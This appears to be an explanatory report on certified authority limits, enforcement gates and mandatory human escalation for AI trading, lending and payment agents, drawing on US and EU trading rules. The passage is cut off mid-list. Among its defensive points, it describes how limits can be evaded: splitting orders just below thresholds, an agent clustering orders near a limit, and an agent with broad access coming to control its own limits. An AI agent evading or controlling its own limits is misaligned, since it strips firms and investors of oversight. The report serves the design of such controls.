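# Certified Authority Limits and Mandatory Human Escalation for AI Agents in Finance

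## AI agents in finance and the limits automated traders already work under

An AI agent in finance is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions, such as sending an order, issuing loan terms or starting a payment, rather than only giving advice. Banks, brokers and their regulators are now working out how much such a system may do alone. One proposal combines certified authority limits with mandatory human escalation. An authority limit is a stated boundary on what an agent may do without a person's approval, as distinct from what it is technically able to do. Certification is a signed finding, based on stated evidence, that an agent and its controls may operate under that limit. Escalation means holding any action beyond the limit until a person approves, changes or refuses it.

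The proposal combines parts of how banks delegate authority to their staff, the rules on automated trading, and newer work on digital payments and identity. No single law or product contains all of these parts.

### From trading algorithms to agents

Computers have placed orders on exchanges for decades. In the older kind of program, a person writes the decision rule in advance. For example, the rule might be to sell 1,000 shares every ten minutes until the position is gone, but stop if the price drops below €40. A tester can feed in a day's prices and see exactly what the program does.

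A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. According to Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a firm that turns a language model into an agent enables it to interpret goals and split them into tasks, call outside tools and data, keep track of where it is between steps, and revise its plan as it goes. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, distinguishes agents from earlier systems by how much they automate. Earlier systems automated a narrow rule or a prediction, while agents increasingly automate the whole chain from gathering information to acting on it. The boundary is not sharp, since plenty of existing trading software also adapts to the market.

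In trading, an agent might watch a portfolio drift away from its target mix, decide which holdings to sell, and place the trades. In lending, one agent retrieves an applicant's file, prices the risk and issues credit terms. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) points to research at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, on agents that manage a bank's cash inside a payment system. These agents choose which payments to release now and which to hold until more money comes in.

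A fixed program also stays the same until someone edits it. An agent often runs on a model that an outside vendor hosts and updates, so its behaviour can change even if the bank leaves its own settings alone. In a credit experiment by Han, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original denial.

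What a model can do and what a firm lets it do are separate choices. Han distinguishes four levels of delegated autonomy, and the same model could sit at any of them:

| | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
| Lending | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
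| Settlement between agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit settlement | Negotiate and settle |

Engineers and regulators call "act with approval" human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person approves each decision. An arrangement in which the agent acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes if needed is usually called human-on-the-loop. Certified limits combine the two, with a person supervising the agent within the limit and approving each decision beyond it.

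### How far firms let agents act

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, published the newest figures on 26 October 2026 in their fourth survey of the sector, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

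Most of these agents make few decisions on their own. In the survey, whose categories overlap, 80% of firms reported agents that support human decisions, 46% agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% of the 105 respondents, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

No more than 9% of these firms used agents, or expected to within the year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, so the 46% probably does not mean that nearly half let software move money within preset rules. The most widely deployed agents were for enterprise productivity and coding, so most of the rule-bound execution presumably happens in back-office systems, where mistakes do less harm.

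Sisodia reports that in the regulators' 2024 survey, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. These are percentages of use cases, while the 2026 figures for agents are percentages of firms, so the matching 2% figures do not show that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

Large trading houses seem to take the same position. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. Han also lists JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard among institutions already deploying multi-agent systems for wealth management and for purchases that an agent initiates. A firm that bars AI from deciding trades on its own can still use agents to prepare trades or to work elsewhere in the business.

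*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide, along with AI vendors and regulators. It found that 52% of the firms were adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that had gone further. Adoption was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. The gap between Cambridge's 52% and the UK's 80% is hard to interpret because the samples differ, the results were published six months apart, and respondents may not mean the same thing by "agent". The UK figures also rest on self-reports from firms willing to finish a long questionnaire.

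The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described a similar pattern in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), though its overview of adoption gives no percentages for agents. It reported that banks were moving quickly in operations and risk management, but more cautiously in front-office functions that involve core financial decisions, because of explainability and heightened risk. It also included human oversight among twelve draft practices for firms. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" to be the near-term norm, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and constrained execution modules. This argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but the UK numbers are roughly consistent with it.

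### Authority limits for people

Banks have always limited how much money an employee can commit, and they developed several kinds of limit long before anyone proposed applying them to software.

A position limit caps how much of an asset a trader may hold at any one time. If the cap is $20 million of a company's bonds, the trader can buy and sell all day without asking anyone, provided the total held stays within the limit. A loan officer's approval limit applies to each loan separately. An officer with authority up to $250,000 can approve a $200,000 loan alone but must pass a $400,000 application to a senior colleague or a credit committee. Dual authorisation requires one employee to enter a payment and another to release it, so that neither can send money out alone.

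US regulation has included a general form of authority limits and escalation since 1998. The rules for dealers in over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that two parties agree directly, away from an exchange), reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), require management to check that procedures exist to authorise specified employees to commit the firm to particular types of transaction, to set any quantitative limits on that authority, and to oversee its use. Risk managers must be independent of, or senior to, the business units they monitor. The firm must also decide in advance how management will respond when someone exceeds the internal guidelines.

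Most of this would still make sense with "specified agents" in place of "specified employees", but the other constraints on a human employee would not carry over. A loan officer with a $250,000 limit can only process so many files in a day, has a career to lose, and will often ask a colleague about an odd application that falls well under the limit. An agent could issue several hundred loans of $249,000 in a morning. The firm therefore also needs a cumulative limit, which caps the total of an agent's actions over a period, and it has to write down the informal reasons an officer would ask a colleague.

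Sisodia offers a rough guide to which decisions a firm can hand over to AI, sorting them by how serious and reversible they are and how well something independent of the AI can verify them. Under this guide, low-consequence, reversible, well-verified actions can run automatically within strict limits, while serious or irreversible ones still need human sign-off, even where verification is strong. The guide synthesizes other people's evidence, and nobody has tested it as a rule, but it helps explain why trading and lending are awkward cases. For example, a firm can undo a bad trade only by trading back at the current price.

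### The US Market Access Rule

Automated traders already work under a form of authority limit. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, and those that let customers send orders there under the broker's identifier. These customer orders carry the broker's name and put its capital at risk, even though the broker did not choose them. The SEC later brought a case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker whose trading software malfunctioned in 2012.

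The central requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations is that brokers set credit or capital thresholds in advance. A broker sets one threshold for each customer and one for itself, with finer ones by sector or security where appropriate, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. If a customer has a threshold of $10 million and has already used $9.6 million, the system rejects a $500,000 order because it would bring the total to $10.1 million. This is a pre-trade control, an automatic check on an order before it reaches a trading venue.

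A second set of checks deals with mistakes. The broker's systems must reject orders that look like duplicates and orders that fall outside appropriate price or size limits, either individually or over a short period. A third set covers legal requirements. Only people and accounts the broker has approved in advance may use the trading systems, nobody may trade a security they are restricted from trading, and surveillance staff must receive execution reports immediately after each trade.

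All these controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot set or loosen its own threshold. The one exception is that, after due diligence and under a written contract, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to know the ultimate client. This exception does not cover the financial thresholds, and the broker remains responsible even for checks it hands over.

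Exclusive control means that neither a client's agent nor the company that built it can adjust the limits on the client's orders. It is less clear how the rule applies when the broker runs the agent itself. The rule gives control to the broker as a firm, and its wording doesn't separate the broker's trading software from its risk software. An agent with wide access to the firm's internal systems could therefore end up both placing orders and controlling the limits on them.

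At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work and document the review. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the notice in which the SEC published the rule, lists this personal certification among the rule's main features. The certification covers only the controls, not any trading strategy, and an order goes through the same checks whether a person, a fixed algorithm or an agent produced it.

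The rule has no step at which a person approves an order over the threshold. In practice, firms get flexibility by changing the threshold. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists questions for firms to ask themselves. Several concern these changes: how the firm adjusts a customer's credit limit, how it trains traders to request an ad hoc adjustment, and whether any automated control restores the original limit afterwards. If nobody reverses a temporary increase, it becomes a new limit without having been reviewed as one. An approval that covers only one order avoids this problem.

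### The EU's RTS 6

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets the details of orders with limited or no human intervention, so the definition covers an agent that sends its own orders.

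Before an algorithm makes its first trade, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems and show that it does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with each venue. A person designated by senior management authorises deployment and every substantial update. The firm records the date and nature of each material change, who made it and who approved it. Before deployment, it also limits the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it uses, which together are already close to an authority limit for an agent.

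Human intervention changes which of these duties apply. The rules on testing and authorisation cover only algorithms that lead to order execution. The regulation's preamble excludes software that picks investments when the resulting orders go out by non-automated means and with human intervention. An agent that only proposes trades to a person who then places them can therefore avoid the testing requirements. That is reasonable if the person examines the proposals, but if they routinely approve them without a review that could change the outcome, the market receives orders from an untested system.

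Once the algorithm is live, every order passes through pre-trade controls. Price collars block orders outside set price bounds, and other limits cap the value of an order, its volume, and the number of messages the firm sends to the order book. A throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

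The provision closest to escalation in the two rule sets is the RTS 6 procedure for orders that a firm still wants to send after its own controls have blocked them. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it. The procedure applies to a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances.

The rest of the supervision is human-on-the-loop, although the European Commission does not use the term. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function both monitor trading in real time, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. A fast program can send many orders in that time, so the pre-trade caps have to limit the damage until somebody reacts.

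If monitoring is not enough, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. RTS 6 calls this kill functionality, commonly known as a kill switch. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. Compliance staff must have access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

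The firm also assesses itself every year. The risk management function writes a validation report on the algorithms, their governance and the continuity plans. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. Nobody outside the firm has to sign it. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It covers much more than the American certification, including the algorithms themselves, but does not require a personal statement by the chief executive.

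### One order through the whole arrangement

Suppose an asset manager lets an agent trade for one of its funds. The agent's authority limit allows purchases of up to €500,000 per order and €5 million per day, in 200 named European shares. The head of risk has signed a certification, valid until the end of June, that this version of the agent and its controls passed the firm's tests for that limit. The portfolio manager has issued a mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of who gave the agent authority, for what, up to what amount and until when. At 10:14 the agent proposes to buy €800,000 of shares in a carmaker. The proposal goes to an enforcement gate, software outside the agent that checks every proposed action and lets it through, blocks it or escalates it. The gate confirms that the mandate is current, that the certification covers the version now running, and that the carmaker is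 on the list. The order exceeds the limit by €300,000, which is the escalation trigger, the condition that sends it to a person. The portfolio manager sees the order, the agent's reasons and the day's running total, and can approve the order, cut it to €500,000 or refuse it. The manager approves it at 10:21. The price has moved since 10:14, so the gate checks the order again before releasing it, and the broker's pre-trade controls check it before it reaches the exchange.

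Both rule sets contain direct precedents for the limit and the gate. Certification has partial precedents in the chief executive's signature and the annual validation report. The signed mandate draws more on payments, since the trading rules only require a firm to know who is authorised and which algorithm sent what. The biggest difference is the seven-minute wait for human approval. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker's systems would reject an order over the threshold, and under RTS 6 a firm may override its own block only in exceptional circumstances. Mandatory escalation makes that exception routine, and a firm that sets cautious limits for a busy agent will be asking its staff for approval many times a day.

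## How an authority limit is written

An authority limit has to be precise enough for software to apply it to every proposed action. Its wording largely determines how often the agent interrupts people and how much damage the agent can do between interruptions.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander AI Lab at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, separates an agent's abilities from its authority most explicitly. Its design, ARIA, mainly concerns groups of agents that each pass their own checks but together produce a discriminatory result. One component deals with what a single agent may do.

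It starts from *D*, the set of all actions the agent is able to take. A first filter removes everything the firm's rules never allow and leaves a smaller set, *D′*. A second filter removes everything this agent has no authority to do at the moment, given its role and the risk of the situation. The remainder is the "effective decision space", or EDS:

EDS = A(C(*D*))

Here C filters actions by what the rules permit, and A filters them by current authority. The agent may act on its own only inside the EDS. Actions inside *D′* but outside the EDS go to a person for approval. Actions outside *D′* are prohibited, even with human approval.

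With two filters, one for actions that need a person's approval and one for actions that are prohibited outright, an approver can extend the agent's authority for one action but cannot waive the firm's own rules. If a firm sets only an approval threshold, no action is prohibited outright, so a hurried approver could authorise anything.

The second filter depends on an authority profile with eight dimensions: execution autonomy, decision scope, materiality (how much is at stake), reversibility, oversight latency (how long a person takes to notice and step in), external exposure, data sensitivity, and the criticality of the agent's tools. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also offer a five-step ladder from "supervised" to "autonomous", but only as a summary for executives. They warn against merging risks into a single score that lets low values elsewhere offset access to payments or the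 right to take irreversible actions.

The scoring method in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It rates systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, the reach of possible damage, and how fast the system's behaviour changes, and suggests mandatory controls when the weighted average is 2.5 or higher. A fraud agent that declines live payments gets 3 for autonomy and 2 to 3 for both reach and changeability. It gets only 1 for reversibility, because nobody can undo the harm to a wrongly refused customer. With equal weights, its average is between 2.0 and 2.5, so the irreversibility has made the agent look safer. Giving irreversible actions a high score instead would fix this case, but an average can still hide one dangerous rating among several mild ones.

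ARIA is a research design that has not been tested in production, and the paper does not claim that Santander runs it. The paper leaves it to future field trials to determine whether bounded authority reduces violations without adding unacceptable delay or workload.

### A ceiling that ignores confidence

For agents that deal with customers, Aldridge and Krawciw reduce the authority limit to a single comparison. Let *v(a)* be the size of an action's consequences, such as the amount of a refund or a change in a credit limit, and let *κ(s)* be the ceiling for agent *s* in its current context. The agent may act alone only if

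*v(a)* ≤ *κ(s)*

Any action worth more than the agent's monetary ceiling goes to a human approver. For actions without a price, such as suspending an account, the firm scores severity on its own scale. The ceiling should be lower for more autonomous agents and for actions that are harder to reverse. The team that builds the agent should not set the ceiling.

This formula does not include the agent's confidence. An agent can be very sure and still wrong, for instance when it reads a customer's ambiguous message as permission for something the customer never wanted. A confidence threshold would let that action through. The ceiling limits how much the error can cost, though it does not detect the error either.

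The drawback is that the approver sees many easy cases. If the ceiling is $500, a $600 refund goes to a person whether it is routine or doubtful. A firm could also escalate actions below the ceiling when the agent's confidence is low, but if high confidence could exempt actions above it, the ceiling would no longer hold in the cases it exists for.

Aldridge and Krawciw add a cumulative limit, *K(s)*, over a rolling window of length Δ:

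sum of *v(a)* over all actions from *t* − Δ to *t* ≤ *K(s)*

If the total exceeds *K(s)*, the agent loses all authority to act alone until someone has reviewed what happened. The support for these ceilings comes from cases, including a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot, and not from a test of the ceilings. They were written for customer service, but the same arithmetic works for orders.

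### Twelve orders of $450,000

An agent manages a $200 million portfolio of listed shares. It may act alone up to $500,000 per order and $5 million per day, counting purchases and sales together. Larger orders go to the portfolio manager, and the agent may not trade derivatives. In ARIA's terms, a $450,000 share purchase at the start of the day is inside the EDS, an $800,000 purchase needs escalation, and a futures contract is prohibited even if the portfolio manager would approve it.

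One morning the agent sends a series of $450,000 orders, each $50,000 below the per-order limit. After eleven orders the day's total is $4.95 million. The twelfth would bring it to $5.4 million, so the gate holds it for the portfolio manager. The twelfth order may be identical to the first, so the gate must use the running total as well as the order itself to classify it.

An agent can produce this pattern without trying to evade anything, since traders routinely split a large order into small ones to avoid moving the price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). The full text, hosted by the Dutch regulator AFM, treats value and volume checks on individual "child" orders as insufficient. Under the briefing, firms should also check the "parent" order and the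 cumulative total of its child orders, partly to catch an execution program stuck in a loop. For an agent, a gate that adds up all orders in the same share and direction is safer than one that relies on the agent's own account of which orders belong together.

ESMA's briefing also distinguishes between soft and hard blocks. A soft block alerts a trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and a trader may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the block's parameters. A trader also may not avoid a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. The agent's $500,000 limit falls between the two, because the agent cannot override it but a person can, for one order. If the firm reused its soft blocks for this limit, the agent could override them itself. The firm also needs a higher hard block, perhaps at $5 million per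 order, in case the portfolio manager approves an order with an extra zero typed by mistake.

The daily limit must also define what counts toward the total. If sales offset purchases, the agent can buy and sell $450,000 of the same share all day while its total stays near zero. If only completed trades count, twelve orders sent at the same moment can each pass because each is checked against the same unused $5 million. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, calculates daily spending only from payments already settled or used. This prevents abandoned requests from using up the budget, but it also leaves out payments still in progress. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, also counts outstanding reservations. It checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, so no other request can come in between.

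The limit's time window matters too. If the limit resets at midnight, the agent can trade $5 million just before Monday's close and another $5 million just after Tuesday's opening. A rolling 24-hour window prevents that, but in twenty trading days the agent can still turn over $100 million, half the portfolio, without human approval. *AESP* therefore applies daily, weekly and monthly budgets together.

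Several agents can also share one allowance. If the portfolio agent passes work to an execution agent and each has its own $5 million, the real limit is $10 million. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for handing work between agents, subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so the two agents can't spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, so assigning one to the second agent increased the first agent's budget. The next version fixed this.

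Finally, the limit has to specify what happens to an action that exceeds it. In *APEX*'s experiments, the spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded with the policy on, because it blocked those that exceeded the budget. The figures do not show how many of the blocked requests were worth paying for. Escalation would let a person judge that, if the amounts are large enough to justify the person's time.

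### What each kind of limit misses

Order value is one of several quantities a firm can use to set a limit. The table applies six of them to the share portfolio. All the numbers except the $500,000 are illustrative.

| Quantity | Possible rule | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Order value | $500,000 per order | Twelve orders of $450,000 |
| Position | $6 million in any one company | Buying and selling the same share all day, at a cost each time |
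| Price distance | Within 2% of the market price | The wrong company's shares at exactly the market price |
| Loss | No acting alone once the portfolio is 3% below its peak | The trades that cause the first 3% |
| Rate of orders | 20 orders per minute | One large mistake |
| Instruments and counterparties | Listed shares, through two named brokers | Any bad trade in a listed share |

The trading-software vendor B2BITS has settings for a maximum value per order, a total for the trading day and a list of permitted asset classes, which together cover the example's rules. An order's value depends on the price the software uses. For a market order, which has no set price, the B2BITS software multiplies the quantity by a price from a market data file. If that file is out of date and the share price has since doubled, a $900,000 order counts as $450,000. A separate cap on the number of shares does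 not depend on the price and would catch some of these errors. EU rules require both value and quantity caps. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for trading, has given the price, value and quantity checks separate machine-readable codes.

FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the trade association for the futures industry, recommends that position limits count orders still waiting in the market as well as current holdings, since those orders could all be filled. But it regards an intraday position limit only as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading. Firms that trade through several systems, or partly by phone, often lack an accurate picture of their positions at the start of the day. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2019) similarly accepts that brokers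 can check only on a "best efforts" basis when a client uses more than one system. An agent that trades through one gate should be easier to track, unless people or other agents trade the same portfolio elsewhere.

A price limit compares the order with a reference price, typically the current market price. The agent's own purchases can push that reference up. If each order may be priced up to 2% above the last price, ten successive orders in a thinly traded share could raise the price by about 22% without breaching the limit. A fixed reference, such as the previous day's close, prevents this but blocks legitimate trading after news moves the price.

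Loss limits are attractive because they measure harm directly, whatever caused it. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent that revises its own strategy and has a circuit breaker for losses. If the account falls by more than a set fraction from its peak, the breaker trips, and a human must confirm each revision until a person resets it. The breaker never tripped, so there is no evidence of how it works in a real loss. The rule would also need adapting for the share portfolio, which can fall 3% in an ordinary bad week for the market through no fault of the agent. Measuring the loss against a market index would avoid most of those false alarms.

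Limits on order rate and counterparties catch problems that the other limits miss. A cap on orders per minute stops a runaway loop before it reaches the daily limit, and a list of permitted brokers stops the agent from trading through an unvetted one. Neither checks whether a trade is sensible. FIA recommends that the system refuse an order by default if nobody has set an order-size limit for the instrument. This default is worth extending to all of these limits, so that forgetting to set one does not leave the agent unrestricted.

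### Lending and payments

A dollar limit works less well when the harmful action moves no money. At the highest level of autonomy in Han's scheme, a credit agent can approve, deny or price a loan. A ceiling of $250,000 per loan restricts approvals. But if *v(a)* measures the money lent, every denial passes, however much it harms the applicant, because no money is lent. A $200,000 loan also passes if its interest rate is two percentage points too low, an error that costs the lender about $4,000 in the first year.

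A lender therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of action. It might let the agent approve loans up to $250,000 at rates within half a point of the standard one, and send every denial to a person. Han's scheme also includes anti-money-laundering work, where the agent closes alerts or passes them on. Closing an alert has no dollar value either, but it may let a criminal keep moving money. The limit could depend on the type of alert or the customer's risk rating.

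The payee of a payment often matters more than the amount. A $40,000 payment to a familiar supplier may be routine until the supplier's bank details change, so the list of permitted payees should contain account numbers as well as names. In Han's scheme, agents that settle with other agents can also negotiate the terms. An agreement may bind the firm before any money leaves, so *AESP* sets separate policy scopes for automatic payment, negotiation and commitment.

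*AESP* also shows how overlapping limits can undermine each other. Within one policy, a payment must pass every check. But if an agent has several policies, the payment goes through as soon as any matching policy permits it. This suits a firm that wants a separate allowance for each vendor, but it also means that a generous emergency policy nobody has switched off will override a strict everyday one. *AESP* relies on a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, which helps only if that person notices how the new policy interacts with the old ones. Applying the strictest relevant limit is safer but leads to more escalations.

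### Working back from a tolerable loss

Regulators mostly let firms decide how large the limit should be. The UK version of the RTS 6 rule on pre-trade controls, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires maximum order values that stop orders of an "uncommonly large" value, but does not define that phrase. Designers of agent systems often leave the size unspecified too. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) treats the calibration of escalation thresholds by risk level and amount as future work.

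One way to derive a number is to start from the loss the firm could accept if everything the agent did alone in one day turned out to be a mistake:

daily limit = tolerable loss ÷ (adverse price move + trading costs)

The adverse move is the worst price move the firm plausibly expects before it discovers the mistake and reverses the trades. Suppose the firm can accept a loss of $400,000, or 0.2% of the portfolio, and assumes a 7% adverse move and 1% in costs. The limit is then $400,000 ÷ 0.08, or $5 million. By the same calculation, a single $500,000 order puts $40,000 at risk.

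The result is reliable only if its assumptions hold. A 7% move may be cautious for purchases spread over many companies, but if the agent spends $4.95 million on one company and its shares halve, the loss is almost $2.5 million, about six times what the firm meant to accept. A limit per company would prevent that. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices bad trades within a day. If nobody checks until Friday, the agent could have made $25 million of them, with $2 million at risk. To keep the original tolerance, the firm would have to cap the whole week's trades at $5 million. Slower review justifies less authority, which is a good reason to include oversight latency in the authority profile.

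The per-order limit is affected by liquidity, meaning how easily a share trades without moving its price. An order for $500,000 is 0.025% of a day's trading in a share with a daily turnover of $2 billion, but 25% if the turnover is $2 million. The firm could set the limit at $500,000 or 1% of average daily turnover, whichever is lower. ESMA's briefing lists liquidity among the factors for firms to consider when calibrating pre-trade controls, alongside volatility, price levels, risk tolerance, the type of trading, the instruments and the venue. According to the briefing, firms should also consider the full range of signals that might drive their algorithms, including signals from AI. FIA's *Recommendations for Risk Controls for Trading Firms* (2010) had already listed the firm's capital and experience as factors, and suggested setting limits at several levels of aggregation.

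A limit that falls as volatility rises keeps the potential loss roughly constant. If the plausible adverse move rises from 7% to 15%, the formula cuts the daily limit from $5 million to $2.5 million. But in turbulent markets, more orders then go to people when they are busiest. A fixed limit is more predictable, but it lets the agent take about twice the risk on such days.

ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and use the results in their reviews. A count of zero over six months may mean that the agent is well behaved, or that the limit is too high to matter. Firms can learn more from how close orders come to the limit. A cluster of orders at $490,000 would suggest that the agent has adapted to the threshold, and ARIA includes monitoring for such repeated approaches to a boundary.

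### Orders that reduce risk

The limits described so far apply equally to buying and selling. If a company in the portfolio issues a profit warning and the agent wants to sell a $3 million holding, the order has to wait for the portfolio manager, as a $3 million purchase would. Delaying the sale leaves the portfolio with a risk that the agent is trying to remove, whereas delaying a purchase adds no new risk.

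The near-collapse of the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2026 shows how much a fund can lose by selling late, although people, not agents, chose its positions. According to press reports cited by Aldridge and Krawciw, the fund had leverage of up to four times on its publicly traded holdings when AI-related shares fell sharply. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell all its public shares in one block at a discount. Its assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that such a fund should commit in advance to reducing its positions at set levels of loss or borrowing, before its lenders force it to. A firm that wants an agent to carry out such a plan cannot also require approval before every large sale.

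According to FIA, even a kill switch may let risk-reducing orders through while it blocks the rest. Similarly, for the share portfolio, the firm might allow sales of existing holdings up to $2 million per order and keep the $500,000 limit for purchases.

The gate then needs its own test of whether an order reduces risk, because the agent's description of the order is not enough. The test must check that the trade makes the position smaller and that the position does not cross zero. If the portfolio holds 100,000 shares and the agent sells 150,000, the portfolio ends up 50,000 shares short. This position is smaller but carries a different kind of risk, because the portfolio now owes shares it does not own and loses money if the price rises. Even with both checks, the test is incomplete for a portfolio with hedges, since selling a holding that offsets another can increase the total risk.

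Sales still need a cap, even when their limits are looser. False news or a corrupted price feed could lead the agent to sell sound holdings, and a large sale in a thin market drives down the price the portfolio receives. In lending, looser limits on actions that reduce risk can also be unfair. Cutting a customer's credit limit reduces the bank's risk, but the customer may have been relying on that credit to pay the rent.

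## What certification can establish, and who signs it

Once a firm has written an authority limit, it needs grounds for letting an agent work under it. "Certification" can mean three different things: a mathematical proof that a control does what its written rule requires, statistical evidence about how often the agent misbehaves, or a signature by which a named person or an outside body takes responsibility for letting the agent run.

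The agent that manages the $200 million share portfolio has limits of $500,000 per order and $5 million per day. A proof could establish that no sequence of orders gets past the gate once the day's total reaches $5 million. It could not establish that the agent buys sensible shares below that limit. Tests can give some evidence of that, but only for situations like those tested. Neither a proof nor a test determines who is accountable to the investors for a loss.

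### Proving that a control follows its rule

Rashie (2026) proposes in *Type-Checked Compliance* that a computer should prove each action compliant before it takes effect. The proposed Lean-Agent Protocol uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the Lean kernel checks whether a proof is valid.

The firm's compliance officers first write a policy in ordinary English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, an AI model that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, translates the policy into Lean code. Aristotle repairs any code that fails to compile, and the firm stores the result.

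Suppose the agent then wants to buy 50,000 Apple shares at $200 each, and the firm has $80 million available. Software between the agent and the broker intercepts the order, looks up the available capital, and turns the order into the mathematical statement that $10 million is at most 10% of $80 million. The statement is false, so no valid proof exists. The system blocks the order and logs the step that failed. At $150 per share, the order would be worth $7.5 million, the kernel would accept the proof, and the order would go out.

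The protocol has no third outcome in which a person decides. A firm that wants escalation would have to write both of ARIA's filters as formal rules and send a person any order that passes the first but fails the second.

Rashie's figure of about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) per check comes from Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for writing rules about who may access what, not from the Lean-Agent Protocol. Amazon tests Cedar by giving the same access requests to a model of it written in Lean and to ordinary code in the language Rust. The Lean model took 5 microseconds per request on average, and the Rust code took 7.

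Checking a proof about a trade also differs from running a Lean program on an access request. Every order contains new numbers, so the system needs a new proof each time. Rashie expects Lean's automated tools to handle simple arithmetic in under a millisecond, but does not measure this in the protocol either. Fetching the firm's current capital from another system could easily take longer. These delays matter little for a portfolio agent that spends several seconds reasoning about each trade, but they matter for high-frequency trading, which Rashie also has in mind.

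Cedar suggests a better use for proof. Amazon used Lean to prove general facts about the language, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, regardless of the order in which the software reads them. Amazon can prove this once, before deployment, and the result covers every future request. The proof is about the Lean model, so Amazon still relies on the comparison tests to check that the Rust code matches it. According to a company post that *AutoCedar* (2026) cites, Amazon also chose Cedar for the policy rules in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for agents.

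In the same way, a firm could prove that its gate never releases more than $5 million of orders in a day, even when twelve orders arrive at once. Attempting a proof also exposes bugs: anyone trying to prove that a handover between agents never increases the total budget would have failed on the early version of *Concordat*, because it accepted negative allowances.

Rashie goes further and argues that only mathematical certainty satisfies the Market Access Rule, because a filter that blocks 99.9% of bad trades leaves the broker without "exclusive control". But in the rule, that phrase refers to who controls the limits. A proof does not establish who controls them, since it holds equally for a limit that somebody loosened yesterday. A proof also assumes that its inputs are correct. If the figure for available capital is a day old, the kernel's proof applies only to yesterday's capital.

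### Translating a policy into formal rules

Rashie names the translation from English as the protocol's main vulnerability. Nobody yet knows the translation's error rate. In the first phase of the roadmap, the firm would measure this error rate by using the system to evaluate live actions after the fact and comparing the results with the decisions of compliance staff.

The example policy already shows what can go wrong. With $80 million available at the start of the day, it has at least three readings:

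- Each trade may use up to 10% of the capital available at the start of the day. Ten trades of $8 million can spend all of it.
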